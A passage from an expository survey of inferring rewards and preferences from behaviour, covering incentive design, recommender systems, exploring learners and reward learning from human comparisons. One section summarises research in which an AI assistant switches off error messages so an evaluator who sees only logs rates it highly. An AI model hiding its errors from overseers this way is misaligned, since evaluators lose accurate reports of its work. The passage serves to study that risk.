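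*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the leader choose each action according to how much she expects to learn from it. She knows β and the form of the follower's cost function, but not all of its parameters. After each round, she estimates the unknown parameters by finding the values that make his past responses most likely. She then takes the action with the most Fisher information, calculated as if her current estimates were correct.

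Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's estimates approach the true values. In simulations with three unknown numbers, they ran the method 50 times for 20 rounds each. The estimates varied less from run to run than those of a leader who chose her actions at random.

The most informative action may be expensive, so they also study a leader who minimises

expected cost − weight × information,

with a weight that shrinks to zero over time. In 300 runs of 100 rounds, this leader got close to her best action sooner than one who only ever minimised her expected cost. The advantage later disappeared.

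This is expected, because Chen and colleagues assume that any wrong estimate predicts different responses from the true one, whichever action the leader takes. A leader who never explores therefore still learns the truth eventually, and exploring only speeds this up. The assumption doesn't hold for the ranger, because if she always patrolled the north, she would never learn how the poacher's payoffs differ when she is in the south.

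### Offering payments to learn hidden rewards

The leader can also change the follower's payoffs directly, by paying him. Economists call the leader in this arrangement the principal and the follower the agent. In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), the principal offers a payment for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total of reward and payment. The principal sees which action the agent chooses but not his reward from it.

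The agent in this model is a perfect optimiser, but the principal can still learn the sizes of his rewards, because payments can make any two options almost equally attractive to him. Suppose a patient dislikes taking his pills as much as he would dislike losing $3 a week. If he takes them when his clinic pays $5 a week more for taking them than for skipping them, the clinic learns that his dislike is equivalent to losing at most $5 a week. If he skips them when the difference is $2, it learns that the figure is at least $2. If the clinic pays enough, it can even observe him choosing an option he would never choose on his own.

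Dogan and colleagues turn this into an estimator. Each choice gives a set of inequalities,

r(chosen action) + its payment ≥ r(other action) + its payment,

one for every action that the agent turned down. The principal sets the reward of one action to zero, since only differences affect his choices, and picks any rewards that satisfy all the inequalities so far. These resemble the inequalities that Ng and Russell derived from a single environment, but new payments keep moving the boundaries, so the set of possible rewards keeps shrinking.

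This works only if the payments vary enough. Dogan and colleagues assume that the range of payments covers every reward the agent could have, and that the principal sometimes draws the payment for every action at random from that range. They prove that if an estimate is wrong by more than b for some action, each round of random payments contradicts it with probability at least α·b², where α is a positive constant.

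Suppose the clinic draws both payments at random between $0 and $10 and believes the patient's dislike is worth $4. It will discover its mistake when taking the pills pays between $3 and $4 more than skipping them, because the patient will then unexpectedly take them. This happens in 6.5% of weeks, so the clinic has a 95% chance of finding out within 45 weeks.

### Balancing learning against earnings

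Random payments are expensive and sometimes reward the patient for skipping his pills, so Dogan and colleagues' principal uses them less and less often. In the other rounds, she works out which action would leave her best off after paying for it, then offers the smallest payment that should persuade him to take it, plus a margin for errors in her estimates.

The principal's regret is how much less she earns in total than a principal who knows all the rewards from the start. Over T rounds, it grows no faster than √(T·log T), so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of actions grows, because in the proof the chance of contradicting a wrong estimate includes a factor that falls by more than half with each additional action.

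Dogan and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of people taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A healthcare provider offered weekly payments for four levels of adherence over 2,100 weeks, or about 40 years. Starting with 19 weeks of random payments instead of 13 reduced the provider's regret by about 71%, but extending this to 26 weeks gave no further improvement. The provider didn't always aim for the highest level, because some patients disliked the treatment so much that persuading them would have cost more than it saved.

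The simulated patients never made a mistake, and each kept the same preferences for 40 years. Real patients might not know at first how much a treatment will bother them. If a patient whose true dislike of the pills is equivalent to losing $3 takes them for an extra $1 before noticing the side effects, the inequalities will permanently rule out the true value.

### Agents who are still learning what they like

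*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) deals with this problem. Here the agent, like the principal, starts out not knowing his rewards, and he learns them by trying different actions. The principal adds up the amounts by which each possible estimate of the rewards violates the inequalities and picks the one with the smallest total, rather than requiring it to satisfy every inequality. The next section returns to the wider subject of inference from people who are still learning.

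Suppose the patient takes the pills for an extra $1 in his first week. Later he turns down $2.00 and $2.80 but accepts $3.20 and $5.00. No single value for his dislike fits all five choices. A value of $1 violates two of the inequalities by a total of $2.80, while any value from $2.00 to $2.80 gives a total of $1.80. The estimate is already close to the true $3, and the early mistake will matter less as he makes more choices.

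Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent's mistakes become rarer, but not that he learns in any particular way. After an initial period, the probability that he picks the wrong action in round t must be at most a constant times √(log(2t)/t). They show that an agent meets this condition if he usually picks the action that looks best and tries random actions less and less often. The principal must keep offering random payments more often than the agent tries random actions, because she can learn little from his choices until he knows his own rewards.

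The uncertainty makes the guarantee much weaker. The bound on the principal's regret now grows at about T^(11/12). Ignoring logarithms, halving the guaranteed average shortfall now takes about 4,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under the earlier bound. Both bounds are upper limits, so the principal may do better in practice.

In simulations, an electricity company paid the operator of a network of batteries to keep some of their capacity in reserve. The contracts lasted from 1,000 to 40,000 hours, and the company offered only random payments for roughly the first 200 hours. With longer contracts, the company's estimates of the rewards improved, and its payments moved closer to those of a company that knew all the rewards.

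### When the follower has a reason to mislead

All these methods assume that the follower responds to each strategy or payment as if it were the last. A follower who knows that the leader is learning from him may do better by imitating someone with different payoffs. The poacher could set traps for a while in an area he doesn't care about, so that the ranger sends her patrols there.

Dogan and colleagues calculate what an agent can gain this way. In one of their examples, the agent has four possible actions. The agent could be a landowner choosing how to use her forest, with a conservation programme paying her.

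| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth to the landowner | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Worth to the programme | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Without payments, she would take action 4. A programme given her true rewards would offer her 2.1 for action 2, leaving her with 6.1 and the programme with 5.9. If she always behaves as if action 4 were worth 7.8 to her, the programme has to offer 3.9 for action 2, so she ends up with 7.9 and the programme with 4.1. She could get almost 10 in total by acting as if action 4 were worth almost 10. If she acted as if it were worth more than 10, the programme would do better to let her take action 4.

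The programme can't discover this by varying its payments, because her choices are the same as those of an honest landowner who really has the pretended rewards. Dogan and colleagues accept that the principal can't prevent such behaviour in their model. Their guarantee still holds, but it now compares the principal with someone who knows the pretended rewards and believes they are real.

They reply that to gain as much as possible, the agent would have to know what each action is worth to the principal and how the principal sets payments, and that few agents know this much. But the landowner can probably gain something by exaggerating modestly, even if she can't find the best possible lie. If she exaggerates too much, the programme stops paying for action 2 and she takes action 4, which is worth 6 to her, only 0.1 less than she would get by being honest.

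The agent does lose something by lying when the payments are random. To keep up the pretence that action 4 is worth 7.8, she has to choose it over action 2 even when the payment for action 2 is higher by up to 3.8. She actually prefers action 2 whenever the difference is more than 2, so she can lose up to 1.8 in such a round. But the principal offers random payments less and less often. With the schedule that worked best in the statin simulation, only about 5% of the weeks would have random payments, so an agent who plans far enough ahead could easily recover her losses. The principal could increase these losses by offering random payments more often, but this would also reduce the principal's own earnings.

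Dogan and colleagues suggest that a principal who has other information about the agent might be able to avoid the extra payments, but they leave this for future research. For example, the principal might know the list of possible rewards but not which action each one belongs to. If the programme knew that the landowner's four rewards were 0, 3, 4 and 6 in some order, the landowner could no longer pretend that one of them was 7.8. She could still claim that actions 1 to 4 were worth 4, 3, 0 and 6. The programme would then pay about 3 for action 2, and her total would rise from about 6 to about 7, instead of to almost 10.

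## How variety in choices, options and people helps

A choice is most informative when the two options are close to a tie. A payment can bring unequal options close to one, but an observer can often get the same effect without a payment by changing which options she offers together.

The observer learns nothing about an option she never offers, and very little about one she offers only next to something much better. Suppose a woman who makes softmax choices with β = 1 chooses a crime film over a documentary 100 times in a row. The observer can be 95% confident that the crime film is worth at least 3.5 more to the woman, but the true difference could be 5 or 50.

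### Measuring a large difference in small steps

If the true difference is 10, the woman picks the documentary about once in 22,000 choices. The Fisher information per choice is p(1 − p) = 0.000045, so the variance of the estimate after N choices is about 22,000/N.

Now suppose the observer knows of nine other films in between, each worth 1 more to the woman than the last. The observer divides the N choices equally among the ten neighbouring pairs. Each pair gets N/10 choices, and each choice gives 0.197 units of information, so the variance for one pair is 10/(0.197·N), or about 50.9/N. The errors are independent, so the variances add up to about 509/N for the whole difference, which is 43 times less than before.

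| Pairs that the observer offers | Variance of the estimate | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crime film and the documentary | 22,000/N | About 88,000 |
| Ten pairs with differences of 1 | 509/N | About 2,030 |
| Four pairs with differences of 2.5 | 228/N | About 910 |
| Random pairs from all eleven films | 510/N | About 2,050 |

Random pairs do almost as well as the ten neighbouring pairs, although some of them waste a choice on two very unequal films. With random pairs, the observer doesn't have to know the order of the films in advance.

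The calculation assumes that each film has one value, whatever film it is paired with, so that the small differences add up to the large one. It also assumes that the woman's β is the same for every pair. Suppose she slightly favours the newer film when two films are much alike, and this adds 0.1 to each of the ten differences. The total will then be wrong by 1, however many choices she makes. The observer can check for such problems by having her choose between films that are two steps apart. Their values should differ by 2, so she should pick the better one 88% of the time.

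### Varying the options and not the choices

To get varied data, an observer should vary the options and let people choose. If she asked the woman to toss a coin between two films, the records would include both films but no information about the woman's tastes.

A researcher can draw each menu at random, so that the options people see don't depend on what the researcher already thinks they like. An online service can sometimes recommend an item it is unsure about. Someone collecting demonstrations can ask for more than the usual one. For example, she could ask a cyclist to show her which way he would go if his favourite street were closed, to learn how he ranks the other routes.

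### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Online services choose what to show people based on what they watched before, so their ordinary data are very different from data collected with random menus. Suppose a film service offers a woman a crime film on 90 evenings and a comedy on 10. She likes both kinds equally and watches half the crime films and half the comedies, so the records contain 45 crime films and 5 comedies. If the service treats these as free choices between the two, it will estimate that crime films are worth log(45/5) = 2.2 more to her than comedies, and it will offer her even fewer comedies.

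An analyst can correct this by weighting each choice by the inverse of the probability that the service offered the item. But this requires a record of those probabilities, and it can't help with items the service never offers. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) points out that uneven competition is also a problem. A film that usually appears next to popular rivals will look worse than it is if the analyst ignores the rivals.

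In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. The users knew almost exactly how much they would like each item, but the recommender's ranking also influenced their choices. A user would choose the top-ranked item over the tenth unless she expected to like the tenth more than six times as much.

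When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, similar users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations. When they retrained the recommenders every round, the choices kept becoming more alike, with no matching gain in how much users liked the items. Only random recommendations avoided this. Users whose choices became most like their nearest neighbour's also tended to be worse off. A preliminary test showed that weighting the data could make users better off and their choices less alike.

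### Experiments on real platforms

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that unintentionally tested what happens when a recommender has to show something it would normally leave out. A short-video platform ran a campaign of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The clips were more likely to appear in some users' feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, these users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and their total viewing by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

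Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. These users had few chances to reveal that they liked such videos, so the recommender kept showing them few. The campaign broke this cycle, and the recommender went on to show them more videos of the same kind. It had learned something about what they would watch, but not whether they were glad to be watching it.

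In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate Netflix viewers' tastes from the effect of recommendations. They fitted a choice model to data from two million US users. In the model, the value of a title depends on what the viewer has watched before, and a recommendation adds a bonus. To estimate the bonus, they assumed that differences in what the recommender showed were as good as random once they had accounted for the data it had on each viewer.

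They checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories of titles more or less prominent. This showed which other titles viewers switched to, and the model's predictions of these switches correlated with the results at 0.86.

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. But this effect explains only 7% of the gap in viewing between users who get the recommendation and an average user who doesn't. About 51% is because the users who get it were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% is because the recommendation affects them more strongly.

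Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate that completely random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16%. A service could collect random data with a much smaller loss by giving random recommendations to only one user in 100, which would reduce total viewing by about 0.16%. The benefits of exploration may even make up for the loss eventually. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports three months of experiments on a large short-video platform, in which exploration brought new and little-known videos to more viewers and improved users' experience in the long term.

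People don't always take up the variety they are offered. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users of the film site MovieLens. One group saw an extra row of deliberately broad recommendations, another also had a slider to adjust how broad they were, and a control group saw neither.

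Among users whose past ratings covered a narrow range of films, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 times in the control group. Among users with broader tastes, those with the extra row rated 13.4 films on average, compared with 9.2 in the control group, but those with the slider added fewer films to their wish lists. The films people rated were about equally varied with and without the new features. The site therefore got more ratings from some users, but those ratings probably didn't cover a much wider range of films. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the new ratings helped the site predict people's tastes.

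### What people reveal while they are learning

People also create variety themselves when they don't yet know what they like. A woman who has just moved to a town may try several restaurants before she settles on one. After that, her visits show which restaurant she likes best, but not how much worse the others are.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study an agent in a bandit problem, like the woman with the four restaurants. Each option has an average reward between 0 and 1, which the observer can't see. They show that an observer who knows the rule the agent follows can work out how much worse each inferior option is than the best one from when the agent gave up on it.

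Suppose a laboratory plans 10,000 tests to find the best way to charge a battery. It tries all the charging methods in turn, and drops a method when its average result is behind the leader's by more than

2·√(2·log(10,000)/t),

where t is the number of times it has tried each remaining method. This margin shrinks as the evidence builds up. If the laboratory drops a method after 295 tries, the margin at that point is 0.5, so the method is about 0.5 worse than the best one. If it drops another after 1,180 tries, that method is only about 0.25 worse.

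Guo and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent tries the inferior option. This is almost as accurate as an estimate made by seeing the results, and no method can do much better. Halving the observer's error requires the agent to try an inferior option four times as often, which makes the agent's own results worse. In tests based on real battery data, with 20 charging methods, the estimates improved as the records grew longer.

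Exploration is informative only if the results affect what the laboratory tests next. If it tested methods at random for a fixed period and then kept to the winner, an observer would learn only which method won. She also needs to know the laboratory's rule in some detail. Guo and colleagues show that if she knows the rule's general form but not the size of the margin, she can still learn that one method is, say, twice as far behind the best as another.

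Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing the rule. They begin with a no-regret learner, whose average loss relative to always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies the learner's previous action loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

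But the observer can't be sure of recovering the rewards of the other actions. Suppose the learner takes the same action every day. The learner has no regret if this action is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, or if all the actions are equally good, so the observer can't rule out either case. The agents that Guo and colleagues study reveal more because their rules make them try every option.

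The observer can also learn more if the learner makes softmax choices based on her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can then work out the differences in value from the log-odds of her choices, as with the man in the two cafés.

For example, suppose thrillers, comedies and dramas are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a woman with β = 1. Once she knows this, she chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If she chooses at random for the first 100 evenings, an observer who counts all her choices will estimate after 1,000 evenings that she values thrillers about 0.91 more than comedies, and comedies about 0.80 more than dramas. After 10,000 evenings, the estimates will be about 0.99 and 0.98, close to the true value of 1 for both.

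Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works if the observer knows β and the learner has tried every action. Their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it again helps if the learner tries every action reasonably often. When actions affect future states, the method recovers the action values only up to one unknown number per state, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

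### Biases that make behaviour more informative

A bias that the observer knows about can make a person's behaviour depend more on what she wants. *Human irrationality*, by Chan and colleagues, describes a grid with a large reward far away and a smaller one nearby. A perfect optimiser goes for the large reward whether the nearby one is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth nothing. An observer who knows about this limit can therefore tell from her route which of the two values the nearby reward has, but can't tell from the optimiser's route.

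Chan and colleagues tested how common this is by simulating people in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. The observer knew the exact type and strength of each person's bias, watched up to 30 steps, and calculated the probability of each of the 64 possible reward functions.

Every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one strength that made the reward easier to infer than perfect optimisation did. Optimism helped most, followed by a tendency to treat all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then softmax noise with β = 10. These comparisons use the most helpful strength of each bias, so they don't imply that a typical bias helps. Extreme biases often made inference worse.

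They found a similar effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. There were four equally likely reward functions, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 25%.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability given to the true reward | Share of the best possible reward earned by a car that uses the inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 50% | 94% |
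| 5 steps | 44% | 98% |
| 7 steps | 25% | 86% |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour distinguished some of the reward functions from the others. The figures in the last column come from a different inference method.

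These advantages depend on a good model of the bias. When the observer treated biased people as softmax choosers, her conclusions were sometimes worse than if she had never watched them. She often did better when she knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. Chan and colleagues suggest asking people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task, but haven't tested this on real people.

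### Working out the mix of people from overall shares

Sometimes an observer sees only the combined choices of a whole population. A cinema, for example, may know each film's share of ticket sales but not who bought the tickets. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study when such shares reveal how many people there are of each type. The types could differ in their tastes, in which options they notice or, for annotators, in their standards.

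They write the problem as

p = M·π,

where π lists the share of each type in the population, M contains the probability with which each type chooses each option, and p lists the overall shares that the observer sees. Suppose a cinema has three types of customer, who make up 50%, 20% and 30% of the total.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Share of all tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime film | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 70% |
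| Documentary | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 20% |
| Comedy | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 10% |

If the cinema knows the probabilities, it can work out the mix of customers from ticket sales. Only type 3 watches comedies, and does so a third of the time, so type 3 must make up 30% of customers. Type 3 also bought half of the documentary tickets. Type 2 bought the other half, which is 10% of all tickets, so type 2 must make up 20% of customers. The remaining 50% are type 1.

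Kops and colleagues show that the observer can tell whether this will work just from which options each type might choose. She must be able to match every type with a different option that it sometimes chooses. Here she can match type 1 with the crime film, type 2 with the documentary and type 3 with the comedy. If such a matching exists, the shares determine the mix for almost all values of the probabilities, and if there is only one, as there is here, they determine it for all values. She still needs the probabilities themselves to calculate the mix.

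If type 2 also watched only crime films, types 1 and 2 would both have to be matched with the same film. The cinema could then learn that the two types together make up 70% of customers, but not the share of each.

Types can also be hard to separate even when no two of them behave the same way. Suppose everyone watches something light on the same proportion of days and something serious on the rest. Each customer always picks the same kind of light film, either comedies or musicals, and the same kind of serious film, either crime films or documentaries, which makes four types. A population with equal numbers of comedy-and-crime fans and musical-and-documentary fans buys the same tickets as one with equal numbers of comedy-and-documentary fans and musical-and-crime fans. Ticket sales show how popular each taste is, but not which tastes go together. A matching exists in this example, but the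 differences between the types cancel out because the proportion of light days is the same for everyone.

With real data, the mix of types is also hard to estimate when the types behave almost alike. If one type picks the crime film 60% of the time and another 50%, an error of 1 percentage point in the crime film's share becomes an error of 10 points in the estimated mix. With 1,000 customers, the standard error of the mix is about 16 points. If the two types picked the crime film 90% and 10% of the time, it would be about 2 points for an even mix.

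An observer who can follow the same people over three occasions may be able to recover the choice probabilities as well as the mix. She needs to know, for example, what share of people watched a crime film, then a comedy, then a documentary. Kops and colleagues prove that, with three types, these shares are almost always enough if she can match all three types with different options on two of the occasions, and any two types on the third. Within each type, people's choices on one occasion must also be independent of their choices on the others. Customers who watch a comedy because they saw a crime film the week before would not meet this condition.

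## When comparisons and ratings identify a reward

AI developers often learn what people want by asking them to judge an AI system's work. For example, a chatbot writes two answers to a question, and an evaluator says which is better. The developer fits a reward function to many such comparisons and then trains the chatbot to score highly on it.

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax choice between two options. The log-odds that the evaluator prefers answer i to answer j are β·(rᵢ − rⱼ), so an observer who knows β can work out the difference in reward. These differences can be added together. If β = 1, 73% of votes favour A over B, and 88% favour B over C, then A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 2 more than C. A is therefore worth 3 more than C, even if nobody has compared those two directly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the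 rewards are unique up to an added constant if votes fit the model and a chain of comparisons connects every answer to every other.

Without such a chain, part of the reward cannot be identified, as with the woman who never chose between a cinema and a restaurant. For example, evaluators may never compare an answer about cooking with one about law. This gap doesn't matter if the chatbot only chooses between answers to the same question.

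Evaluators could instead rate each answer out of ten, which would show directly how much better one is than another. But Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that rating takes extra effort, and that people find it hard to judge how strong their preferences are.

### Judging results or judging decisions

Evaluators sometimes compare two clips of behaviour, such as two short drives by a delivery van. Developers usually assume that evaluators add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that evaluators judge by regret, meaning how much worse the van's decisions were than the best ones available. When moves have certain results, the regret of a clip is

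value of the starting point − (rewards in the clip + value of the end point),

where both values assume the best possible driving from then on.

Suppose the van gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so an evaluator who judges by total reward has no preference. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With β = 1, an evaluator who judges by regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

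Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of equally long clips reveal which policies are best, even if the observer doesn't know γ. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do this in three situations:

- Evaluators never make random mistakes. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Evaluators prefer a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is only worth taking if the win is worth 11.
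- The task can end at different times. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, each step earns the van 1 and it should never arrive. Equally long clips gain the same amount, so the votes don't change.
- Each clip contains a single step and the observer doesn't know γ, which has no effect on the reward of one step.

The second problem would disappear if evaluators also compared clips of different lengths, since the longer clip would gain more from the added constant.

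Regret-based votes can't reveal potential shaping, because shaping changes the values of a clip's start and end points by amounts that cancel out its change to the summed reward. These votes show how the van should drive on the present roads, but may not show how it should drive if the roads change. Noisy votes based on summed reward can reveal shaping, as Skalse and colleagues' results imply.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching participants the rewards of a delivery game and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model typically assigned people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when samples were small, though both models did well with large samples. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which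 is harder in tasks they don't know.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An evaluator may not see everything an AI system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. She judges each log by averaging the total reward of the sequences of events that could have produced it, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is.

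If she saw everything, noisy comparisons would reveal the total reward of every course of events, up to a constant. If she sees only the log, they reveal the average reward over the courses of events that could have produced it. Suppose the log contains a message that an installation succeeded. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant worked normally and a 20% chance that it first switched off error messages. If success is worth 5 to her in the first case and 3 in the second, she values the log at 0.8·5 + 0.2·3 = 4.6. She would value it the same if success were worth 0 in the first case and 23 in the second. Her comparisons fit both pairs of rewards equally well, but an assistant trained on the second pair would learn to hide its errors.

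Lang and colleagues prove that her votes determine the total rewards up to a constant if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

B is a table of her beliefs, with a row for each log and a column for each course of events. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the totals that averages to zero in every row, which she wouldn't notice. Γ adds up rewards over time, and its image, im Γ, contains all the totals that some reward function could produce. The condition therefore requires that she notice every nonzero change that a reward function could produce.

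In another of their examples, the condition holds although the evaluator can't see everything. An empty log could mean that the assistant installed a package successfully or that it never tried. Her votes on this log reveal only an average of the total rewards for these two cases. But each total is a sum of rewards for individual steps, and any change to those rewards that altered the two totals would also change her votes on other logs.

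The observer also has to know the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the totals. In four simulated cases, a method that ignored the evaluator's limited view never found the best behaviour, while one that was given her beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the votes were ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

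Real evaluators probably do not assign a probability to every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand held the ball when the hand was only in front of it. An observer who knew this could infer that they approved of grasping, not of what the hand really did. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs vary enough between observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical, and they leave others to test whether AI models could describe people's beliefs.

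### Answers that are close and differences that are hard to see

Evaluators can also miss something in plain view. Suppose two answers to a medical question read equally well, but one gives a dangerous dose. If few evaluators notice, the vote may be nearly even, and the Bradley–Terry model will assign the two answers nearly equal rewards.

Xing models this by letting attention vary from one pair to the next. The log-odds of a vote are

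η + β·(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards that the evaluator would give after considering everything relevant. β is now low when the difference is hard to see. The default η covers habits that have nothing to do with these rewards, such as picking the first answer. Here are three explanations for a vote in which 55% prefer the first answer, which gives log-odds of 0.2.

| Explanation | True advantage of the first answer | β | η |
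| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answers are close | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| The difference is hard to see | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The first answer is worse, but evaluators tend to pick it | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Xing's proof that votes alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults is short. Take any rewards at all, and any β that isn't negative, for each pair. Then set

η = observed log-odds − β·(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The model now fits every vote exactly. If we rule out defaults, the votes still fit any rewards that rank each compared pair as the majority did, because β for each pair can be the observed log-odds divided by the difference in reward. We can then tell from the votes which answer in a pair is better, but not by how much.

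### A fitted ranking that contradicts a correct majority

Although votes can't reveal attention, they can sometimes show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If each answer has a single reward and β is the same for every pair, the log-odds around any closed loop add up to zero, because

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Xing proves that some set of rewards fits all the votes exactly if and only if every loop passes this test.

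In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators see the difference between B and C much more easily than the difference between A and either of them. The table uses small log-odds of 0.5 for B against C and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs.

| Pair | True difference | β | Votes for the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
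| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52% | 57% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 58% |

The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5 rather than 0, so no rewards fit all three votes. If the developer fits the model with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives A a reward of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C 0. B comes out above A because it beats C by a larger margin than A does. More votes would only make the developer more certain of this ranking.

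A set of votes can pass the loop test and still mislead. If evaluators give longer answers a fixed bonus, the bonuses cancel around every loop, but the fitted reward still includes a bonus for length that the evaluators might reject on reflection.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. After leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured by sums of squares, could not come from any single set of rewards. Random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

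The Bradley–Terry model is therefore false for these votes, but it still accounts for almost 96% of the variation. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence against the model weakened (p = 0.06). Limited attention is only one possible cause of the loops. The votes come from many people who asked different questions, and combining such votes can create loops even without limited attention.

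### The cost of low attention

When attention is low but not zero, enough votes can in principle show which answer is better, provided there are no defaults. Suppose one answer is better by δ, and we want to pick the right one at least 95% of the time. From Xing's bound, we need at least

3.24/(β²·δ²)

votes. With δ = 1, this is about 4 votes when β = 1, 324 when β = 0.1 and 32,400 when β = 0.01. When β = 0, no number is enough.

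A near-even vote is therefore informative only if evaluators could see the difference. Its Fisher information, β²p(1 − p), is close to zero whenever β is.

### One reward for many people

Even careful evaluators may want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a developer fits one reward to everyone's votes. Suppose three equally large groups judge the length of summaries.

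| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But with β = 1, they win 50.3% of votes against long summaries, because two groups slightly prefer medium and the first group's strong preference for long still counts as only one vote per person. Medium summaries beat short ones by the same margin, so the fitted reward ranks them first.

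In general, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys of Americans. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

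They also prove that no method can use anonymous votes to reliably rank answers by average reward. Even defining that average requires measuring everyone's reward in a common unit, which Shirali and colleagues in effect do by giving everyone the same β.

### What a second vote from the same person adds

Anonymous votes don't even show why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares situations like these, all of which produce an even split.

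| Situation | Two people disagree | A person disagrees with her own earlier vote | People who abstain if they can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half the people always prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a view, but the form requires a vote | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice identifies the second situation, and letting them abstain identifies the third. A developer might respond to wavering by collecting more votes, to lasting disagreement by giving people different answers, and to abstentions by asking a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the first two columns of percentages measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. They tested this only on simulated votes. They also assume that a person's second vote is independent of the first once we know her tastes, which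 would be false if she remembered her first vote and wanted to seem consistent.

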